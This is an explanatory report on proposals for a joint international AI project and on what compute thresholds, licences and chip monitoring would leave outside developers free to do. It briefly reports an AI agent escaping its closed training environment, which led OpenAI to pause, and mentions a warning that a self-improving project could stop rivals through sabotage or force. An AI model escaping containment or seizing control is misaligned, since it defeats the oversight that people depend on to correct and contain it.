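# What happens to AI developers left outside a joint international AI project

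## The joint project idea and the developers it would leave out

A joint international AI project is a proposed arrangement in which several governments would sponsor and oversee one effort to build the most advanced AI, and would forbid or restrict similar work by everyone else. According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, such proposals generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) No joint project exists as of December 2026.

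If governments started a joint AI project, much of today's industry would probably be outside it. An outside developer is a company or group that trains AI models and that the project has neither absorbed nor hired. What it could still do depends on how companies make these models and which steps a government can see.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text, and often images and sound, and output text. A network's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that determine what it does. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights.

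Most of the work used to happen in pretraining, and a large part still does. The developer gathers trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, and trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use, because it only continues text.

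Post-training turns the model into a product. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then set it tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly at this stage. Anyone who has the weights can do a small version of this, called fine-tuning, which costs very little compared with the original training run.

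Then comes deployment. The developer copies the weights onto many servers and runs them for users, and every answer takes some computing power.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted to restrict frontier training could require a licence for runs above a threshold like this.

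Computing power ("compute") is the natural place to set such a limit because the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are so hard to track. Researchers carry algorithms in their heads, and data is easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so officials can track sales, count chips and inspect the buildings that house them. A handful of companies design the advanced chips, a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A site with 100,000 advanced chips is also difficult to hide because it draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

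A fixed limit on training compute has two big weaknesses. Algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year, and the limit effectively gets looser without anyone changing it. The limit also restricts training a model much more than running or modifying an existing one, because those take far less compute than the original training.

That second hole is why it matters how a developer releases a model. With API access, customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. The developer can log what customers do, refuse some requests, raise the price, or close the account. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model in private, fine-tune it, or train the refusals out of it. The developer cannot take the model back. An outside company that builds on the project's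 API therefore depends on the project's continued permission, while one with a copy of some open weights can carry on whatever the project decides.

### Why some people want a single project

The most common argument is about racing. A company that slows down to check its work can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment it was training in. The technology journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can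 get* that the company's leaders say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They were arguing for shared rules when they said so and gave no figure, but the argument does predict this kind of loss.

Merging the leading companies would end the race among them. It would not constrain developers who stayed out, so the joint project idea also includes a restriction on them.

If the project were the only place doing frontier training, its managers could pause for six months to study a worrying result without anyone overtaking them. How long they could pause depends on their lead, meaning the time outsiders would need to reach the project's present capability. A six-month pause would still leave them about 18 months ahead if they started with a two-year lead, but if the lead were only four months, outsiders who kept working would catch up before the pause ended.

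A third aim is to keep the weights safe. They are the whole product of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they fit on a few hard drives. Someone who steals them gets the model without the chips. It is easier to guard one set of sites to military standards than to bring half a dozen competing companies up to that level. (It also puts everything worth stealing in one place, so this reason seems weaker than the one about racing.)

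The last reason is control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November 2026 that power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A project with several governments on its board would return some of that power to governments and spread it over more than one country. Forethought also warns that if AI speeds up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. Its researchers therefore prefer a coalition of democracies under explicitly temporary arrangements, with major benefits for countries that don't take part and credible reassurance about their sovereignty.

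Critics can raise the same worry about the idea, since a single project is itself a concentration of power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with helping to prevent such concentration. Amodei (2026) has a different objection, at least to the pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

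The best-developed case for a joint project comes from Forethought, which prefers a project led by the United States in which other countries would have a say over a small number of decisions. Forethought claims this would carry much less catastrophic risk than a project run by the United States alone. The claim doesn't compare a joint project with today's several competing companies, so it is less persuasive to somebody who thinks governments won't take over AI development at all. Forethought also describes most of the series as work in progress that it doesn't plan to continue.

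### Who would be outside

The leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies that sell access to their best models but don't release the weights. They are the obvious candidates for a merger or a contract with the project, which would start at a disadvantage without their staff and chips.

The next group is large US companies that train general-purpose models but are not usually in front, such as Meta and SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models. They have the money and enormous data centres to do a lot on their own if nobody stopped them. They also disagree about whether anyone should slow down. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A project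 that took in only willing companies might well leave out the ones keenest to keep going.

China's AI developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Several publish the weights of their strongest or nearly strongest models, which trail the best American ones by months. Whether these companies would be part of the project depends almost entirely on whether China joined. If it didn't, the project's members would have no direct legal authority over the companies' work in China.

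Europe has few companies that train large general-purpose models. The best known, Mistral in Paris, also does specialist work. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). Neither side disclosed a budget. Many smaller firms and university groups build models for one field, such as protein structure or weather, and most of these models need far less compute than a frontier model.

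By far the largest group trains no frontier models. These companies pay for someone else's model through an API, or download an open one, and build a product around it, such as an assistant for lawyers, a coding tool, or a customer-service system. Some also fine-tune the model, which makes them developers in a small way. A ban on frontier training would barely affect their daily work, but they would care a great deal about who supplied the model and on what terms.

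Even a project that included all of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out most of the world's AI developers. If governments contracted only one of the three, the project would also leave out two of the world's strongest research teams.

### Official talks in late 2026

Governments have talked about AI constantly since the summer, almost always about rules for companies that go on developing it separately. In September the leaders or ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN member states to consider a new international body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed its possible jobs as setting standards, verifying compliance, and convening states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The body would not develop AI itself. Neither the United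 States nor China signed the call, and nearly all the companies such a body would need to supervise are based in those two countries.

The closest thing to a joint project is the Kyoto Vision, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed in October. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), it aims to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, to give researchers more access to advanced computing and to try new ways of funding science, but its aims do not include building a shared frontier model.

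At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies themselves must be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office when the one-year deadline arrives.

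In a video message at the Barbados summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of access to markets. Such a condition could put pressure on outside developers without requiring any authority over the countries where they train their models.

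Washington has taken a lighter approach. In September, President Trump brought together several top executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times described as mainly about self-regulation. The same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The United States has also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The essay also proposed US legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general.

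The most ambitious company proposal came from OpenAI on November 30, when Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on shared limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

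As a common yardstick they suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Take a passage of N tokens, and let p_i be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position i. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number and developers already compute something like it during pretraining. But two companies' scores are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text and neither was trained on it. Perplexity also captures little of what post-training adds, and current AI agents get much of their skill from post-training. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model considerably more capable.

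Under this plan each company would keep its own models and go on competing below the limit, so none would have to merge or shut down. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. It is also unclear what would restrain a developer that never agreed to the limits.

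## Degrees of exclusion in the main proposals

A joint project would include some companies and exclude the rest, unlike Altman and Brockman's plan. The excluded companies could end up anywhere from owning a large share of the project to facing prosecution for a training run.

### Positions a company can hold

Six positions cover most of the possibilities.

| Position | What the company does | What it lacks |
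|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Builds the project's model for pay, while remaining a separate company | Ownership of the model and the final say over its release |
| Merged partner | Hands its staff, chips and weights to the project | An independent existence as a frontier developer |
| Shareholder without votes | Owns part of the project and collects a share of the profits | Any say in decisions |
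| Licensed developer | Trains its own models within limits that officials set | Freedom to match the project's model |
| Customer | Uses the project's model through an API | The weights, and any guarantee of continued access |
| Banned developer | Nothing at the frontier, though it has the skill and money | Legal permission |

Contractors and merged partners are inside the project. Any other company that trains AI models is an outside developer, no matter how large its stake in the project or how much it buys from the project.

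The positions overlap. One company could own shares, pay for API access and train small models under licence, but be banned from training large ones.

### One legal facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a very strict design. Governments would sign a treaty to set up a single, highly secure facility, the only one allowed to train AI models above a certain amount of computing power. All other advanced development would become illegal. The facility's staff would work slowly, starting with models about as capable as existing ones, trying to make them provably safe, and building stronger ones only if they succeeded.

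Enforcement would begin with each signatory ordering the cloud companies on its territory to block training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. Signatories would check on one another, keep a directory of advanced chips, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would also lower the size limit as algorithms improved.

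The cloud rule looks effective against a start-up that rents its chips but is much weaker against the biggest developers. Google both sells cloud computing and trains frontier models, so it would have to police itself, and a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to refuse it service. Governments would need the chip directory and physical inspections for these companies, which matter most.

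Much AI work could continue outside the joint project, including systems for a single field, such as medical imaging or fraud detection. For general models, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds. Above the lower one, a developer would face close monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits by its own government. Above the higher one, training would be illegal by default. In some versions, the consortium would also run a "compute bank", which would let outsiders use its chips remotely while it monitored what they ran. This could be quite useful to a university, but would do little for a company whose main research had become illegal.

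The leading AI companies have no obvious way to join the consortium. It would recruit individual scientists on strict terms, and the proposal has no procedure for hiring or absorbing whole firms. A fallback plan would replace the single site with fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. Existing companies could conceivably become those labs, though Hausenloy and colleagues don't suggest it. They also don't discuss compensation for investors.

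It is also unclear what would happen to models that companies had already trained. The moratorium covers training runs, which suggests that OpenAI could keep selling access to an older model. But the plan also calls for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", which might rule that out. The answer would determine whether an excluded company kept its income for a few years or lost it at once. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the laws needed for a ban, and they seem to have left out the treatment of existing companies as well.

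### A project that hires companies

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) has a place for companies both inside and outside the project. It includes a draft treaty for an organisation he names "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their stakes, and its managers hired outside companies to develop the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

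MacAskill's proposed AI project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chip production. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part.

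The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members. Votes would follow equity, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including which company gets the development contract, would require two-thirds of the votes.

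Whether the United States could choose the contractor alone depends on whether non-voting shares count towards the total, which MacAskill leaves open. If all equity counts, the nine founders together have 67%, just over two-thirds, so the United States would need allies. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were excluded, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass the test alone. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the voting clause of the draft treaty omits this requirement. Companies competing for the contract would care a lot about which version survived, since it would determine whether they had to persuade one government or several.

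MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of possible contractors. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly so that companies would want the work. It would own the resulting models, and transferring the commercial rights to a company would require another two-thirds vote. A contractor might therefore get the rights to the most valuable product in the world or receive only a fee.

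A company that lost could still buy non-voting shares that pay a portion of the profits, but only countries would sit on the board. The terms on who may buy are inconsistent. The main proposal allows any company or individual to buy shares, but the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. Alphabet, Google's parent, would qualify, while Mistral is worth far too little.

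The losing company could also keep training models below the threshold, which the draft treaty sets at 10^27 FLOP. Under the draft, the project could approve a larger run if the developer accepted oversight to show that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The proposal's summary, however, would have members ban every frontier run outside the project. This difference could matter to a company that wanted to build, say, a very large robotics model.

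Outside the member countries, the terms attach to governments and not to companies. A non-member country is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained above the threshold without permission and has not attacked members, for example by hacking them. Its rewards include

- a share of the profits, with half of the 10% split equally among countries and half by population
- paid API access to whichever models the project chooses to open up
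- trade in products developed by AI
- a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty

A country that loses its standing loses all of this, and members cut it out of trade in anything related to AI.

The profit share would be small for most countries. If 150 qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03% of the profits, plus an amount based on its population. Access and trade are probably stronger incentives to join. Only members would have the right to buy frontier chips, so a developer in a non-member country that follows the rules might be allowed to train below the threshold but lack good chips for it.

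Because the rewards are tied to countries, an app developer in China might lose access to the project's model if DeepSeek trained too large a model. MacAskill writes that countries must not "themselves" have tried to train such models, which leaves it unclear whether a private company's training run would count. If it did, governments would have a strong reason to police their companies, but otherwise a country could keep its benefits while its companies trained such models.

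Like the MAGIC plan, the draft has no terms for compensating companies that must close a frontier programme. It also does not specify how long a contract lasts or whether a losing bidder can try again.

### Development that stays in companies

Some writers oppose starting with a new intergovernmental body. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out an alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), in which one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government rules, and investors and governments around the world could buy their shares. He describes this as basically the status quo with improvements, such as stronger corporate governance and better protection against governments seizing the companies.

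If several companies do the work under Bostrom's proposal, hardly any developer is legally excluded. A developer can fail because its models are worse or it runs out of money, but nobody has forbidden it to try. If only one company does the work, Bostrom says the American government could require a licence for AGI projects and grant it only to that company, or force the others to merge with it. He doesn't favour either version, so the degree of exclusion depends almost entirely on which one governments choose.

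Unlike Intelsat for AGI, Bostrom's proposal would let companies and individuals buy votes. His illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Everyone might be able to buy the cheapest class, while the others might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) sketches a more gradual route. Companies would first have to notify governments of large training runs, and might later need approval in advance. The United States and its allies would start a pilot project with companies, expand it if it went well, and only then "fold in remaining projects". Governments would have strong leverage throughout because they could deny advanced chips to companies that didn't comply.

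A single company could therefore be a licensed developer for years before becoming a merged partner. That gives it time to adapt, but also to organise against the merger. Belfield concedes that the case for this approach would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers make progress without ever more compute.

### Monopoly by law and monopoly by lead

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI. He would accept either a legal monopoly, where the law forbids everyone else to develop it, or a practical one, where others are allowed to try but can't keep up.

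Under a legal monopoly, an outside company needs a licence, and officials can stop a training run without one. Under a practical monopoly, the company can train whatever it likes, but it will have trouble finding investors to fund a model that is likely to be second-best.

How large would the project's lead have to be? A rough calculation is possible from figures in Belfield, who puts a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's within reach by 2030. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this is growth of about 3.7 times a year. If outsiders' largest runs grew at that rate, a project with runs three times larger would be ahead by

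ln 3 / ln 3.7 ≈ 0.84 years, or about 10 months.

With runs ten times larger, the sizes MacAskill proposes, the figure is about 21 months. Ten months would be enough for the six-month pause in the earlier example but would leave little room for a second. The calculation assumes that only compute matters, but an outsider with better algorithms would close the gap sooner.

Bostrom doubts that money alone would stop outside developers. He thinks any joint project feasible at present would probably be too small to gain a commanding lead, and that companies and powerful countries would still have incentives to continue their own work. In his view, stopping them would take a binding agreement. This seems right for a project that starts today, when several well-funded companies are close together at the frontier of AI development.

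Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI starts improving itself very quickly, a joint project could become a de facto world government and stop rivals through sabotage, persuasion or force, without any law against them. How likely this is depends on how fast the improvement goes, how long it lasts and how little it relies on anyone outside the project. Outsiders would be worse off than under a legal ban, because a ban would come with courts and a licensing office.

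Governments could also create a monopoly that falls between the two kinds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, an American law under which the president can make companies accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. If the government used it to take up most of the available computing power, other companies would remain private but could not do frontier training, even though no statute forbade it. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. If it does, companies might also be forced to become contractors, so being inside the project would not always be better than being outside it.

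According to an Oxford paper, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an international monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. One likely reason for the less invasive monitoring is that any large training run outside the single permitted site would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to study the model to decide whether it was acceptable.

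### A company that owns a tenth of the project

Under Intelsat for AGI, a large AI company that lost its bid for the development contract could still buy 10% of the project, which would be nearly half of the equity on sale. It would then own about five times as much as the average founding member other than the United States. Each of those founders would have votes, access to a kill switch for the project's data centres and, if the technology allowed, a piece of the encrypted weights, but the company would have none of these. It could buy API access like any other customer and train models below the threshold, but it couldn't build a successor to its own best model without permission.

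A company with a 10% stake in the project is still an outside developer by the definition above. If it took $1 billion of profit from the project with a competing model, it would lose only $100 million through its shares and come out $900 million ahead, so the stake can't replace the ban. The stake might do more to soften political opposition, since shareholders who expect dividends from the project have less reason to fight it. MacAskill says he lets companies in partly to make the plan more palatable to the private sector.

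However, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A tenth of the capital for one such run would be $100 billion, which would be hard for a company to raise just as its main line of research was closing. One remedy would be to give losing companies equity in exchange for their data centres. The draft treaty lets member countries contribute goods and services instead of money, but it doesn't extend this option to companies.

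This case can't arise under MAGIC, because there are no shares. The company would have to stop, and whatever it received would depend on its own country's law.

Under open global investment, a company that lost the government contract could buy shares in the official developer, but they might carry very few votes. Suppose the developer has issued 900 shares with one vote each and 100 shares with 1,000 votes each, all paying the same dividend. If the company bought 100 of the ordinary shares, it would collect 10% of the profits and cast about 0.1% of the votes. If governments had chosen the version with several developers, the company wouldn't need the shares, since losing a government contract would not stop it from training its next model.

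## Which training outsiders would still be allowed to do

Any joint project that restricts outside developers needs a rule for how large a training run they may still do. The published proposals set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest would bar outsiders from training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a free Chinese model from 2024, while the loosest would let them train one as large as any whose size is publicly known.

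### How a licence would work

The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft treaty would halt frontier AI development everywhere, with the United States and China in charge. It doesn't include a joint project, but a project that wanted to police outsiders would need much the same rules and means of enforcing them.

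The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and learning from scored attempts. Chips can work with shorter or longer numbers, so a developer might choose a format that makes its run look smaller. To prevent this, officials would measure a run by its actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

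Below 10^22 FLOP a developer could train without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the steps are as follows.

1. Before the run starts, the developer's government reports it to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. American and Chinese inspectors go to the site and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing, and either side can refuse.
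3. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and presumes that anyone who does it is trying to build superintelligence. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and that training can't be undone.

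Mistral would need approval from the US and Chinese governments to do a 10^23 FLOP training run in France, and would have to open its data to both. That is a lot to ask, because its competitors are mostly American and Chinese.

In Intelsat for AGI, an outside developer would apply to the project for approval. Forethought's draft treaty does not list approval of outside runs among the major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, and the United States, with 52% of the vote, could approve or reject a run alone. Because the project would be ruling on its competitors' plans, an outsider could reasonably doubt that it would get a fair hearing, and the draft provides no appeal.

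Current laws do not provide for comparable inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the European Union, the United States and Britain and finds that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission has no independent technical means of checking how much compute a developer used.

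### The published lines

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a compute threshold. One is the MIRI draft. The others are a paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table adds the two joint-project designs.

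| Proposal | Oversight or licence from | Ban from |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| MAGIC | No figure | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | No figure | 10^27 FLOP, unless the project approves |

Miotti, who also co-wrote MAGIC, backed a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and one of 10^27 in 2025. Hausenloy and colleagues chose the 2023 figure to suit that year's frontier models. MIRI justifies its low threshold by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that a low threshold leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve.

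Comparing known models with each line shows how much training it would still allow. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures below come from Scher and colleagues. Most of the others are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs.

| Model | Approximate training FLOP | MIRI draft | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Legal | Legal |
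| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Llama 3 70B | Just under 10^25 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| GPT-4 | Above 10^25 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |

Under MAGIC or the MIRI draft, a company outside the project would not be allowed to repeat a training run that a mid-sized Chinese laboratory did in 2024. Under Intelsat for AGI, it could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list, without asking permission.

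The 10^27 limit is probably tighter than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the biggest runs passed 10^27 around the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could then already be over the limit, and would have to shrink their next runs if they ended up outside the project.

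### Sixteen chips

A ban at 10^24 FLOP is hard to enforce because a run of that size doesn't need a large building. The MIRI draft would therefore also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The number follows from the FLOP lines. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 runs about twice as fast, and a realistic but optimistic developer might keep it busy half the time. Sixteen chips then do

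16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second,

which reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week but takes two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal private cluster could slip past the monitoring line, but would need a lot of patience to reach the banned one.

A training run at the lower limit would take 100 chips about four months. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of that size fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on any commercial building. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need big cooling plants and draw around 10 megawatts, but detection gets much worse below that size. A 10^27 run would take 10,000 chips more than three years, so a developer would need about 100,000 to finish in four months. Officials could therefore enforce the higher limit mostly by watching large sites, but to enforce the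 lower one they would have to account for nearly every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner.

The 16-chip limit would hardly affect hobbyists, but it would affect many small organisations, since three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed it. A university department with that much equipment would have to declare it and accept monitoring, or move the chips, which it would still own, to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues compare this to renting cloud computing and don't consider it especially burdensome. That seems fair for most users, though perhaps not for a hospital with confidential records.

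### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

A fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve, and effective compute measures by how much:

E = C × a^t

Here C is the actual number of FLOP, a is the yearly gain from better algorithms and data, and t is the number of years since officials set the line. If a is 3, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute a year later. Suppose an outsider does a legal run of 10^27 FLOP two years after the treaty starts. Its effective compute is

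E = 10^27 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^27.

The run is within the limit, but the model is about as good as one that would have needed nine times the limit when the treaty began.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison implies that training became two to five times more compute-efficient each year.

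Scher and colleagues use 3 as the value for a, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between about 3 and 4. These mostly leave out improvements in post-training. Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Over two years, that range would make a run at the limit equivalent to a run 4 to 2,500 times its nominal size. This is too uncertain to safely write a schedule of future limits into a treaty.

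The yearly gain might also fall under a cap. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining came from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI cites its finding that switching from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. So some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from developers using more compute, which the cap would stop. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the cap would be at least a million times higher. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

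Some recent evidence points the other way. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of how poorly they predict text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks this is mostly a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied its saved-up research and spare chips all at once. That seems plausible. The curve reflects both larger runs and better algorithms, so it can't show that *a* has risen.

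### What the count can miss

Some limits might count only pretraining. The MIRI draft counts post-training as well, but the Intelsat for AGI draft refers only to training a model above 10^27 FLOP, without defining training. The distinction matters because a lot of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model's attempts are scored. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. On a measure of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127.

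Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 probably took less compute in total than GPT-4.5, so even a count of all training compute would probably have ranked it lower, although it was the more capable model.

A limit on pretraining alone would push developers further in this direction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on pretraining loss. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that laboratories would try to get more capability out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

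Fine-tuning opens another gap, because a developer can start from somebody else's model and do only the last part of training, which takes little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability under a training limit. Two others are reusing parts of existing models and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. The remedy is to count all the compute that went into a model, whoever used it. The MIRI draft has a separate ceiling for post-training, but its definitions don't specify whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a company could do a series of runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP, and never file a report.

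The last of the four techniques needs no training at all. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing legal threshold is silent on this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that adds the two kinds of compute:

score = w₁ × log(training FLOP) + w₂ × log(FLOP used when running the model)

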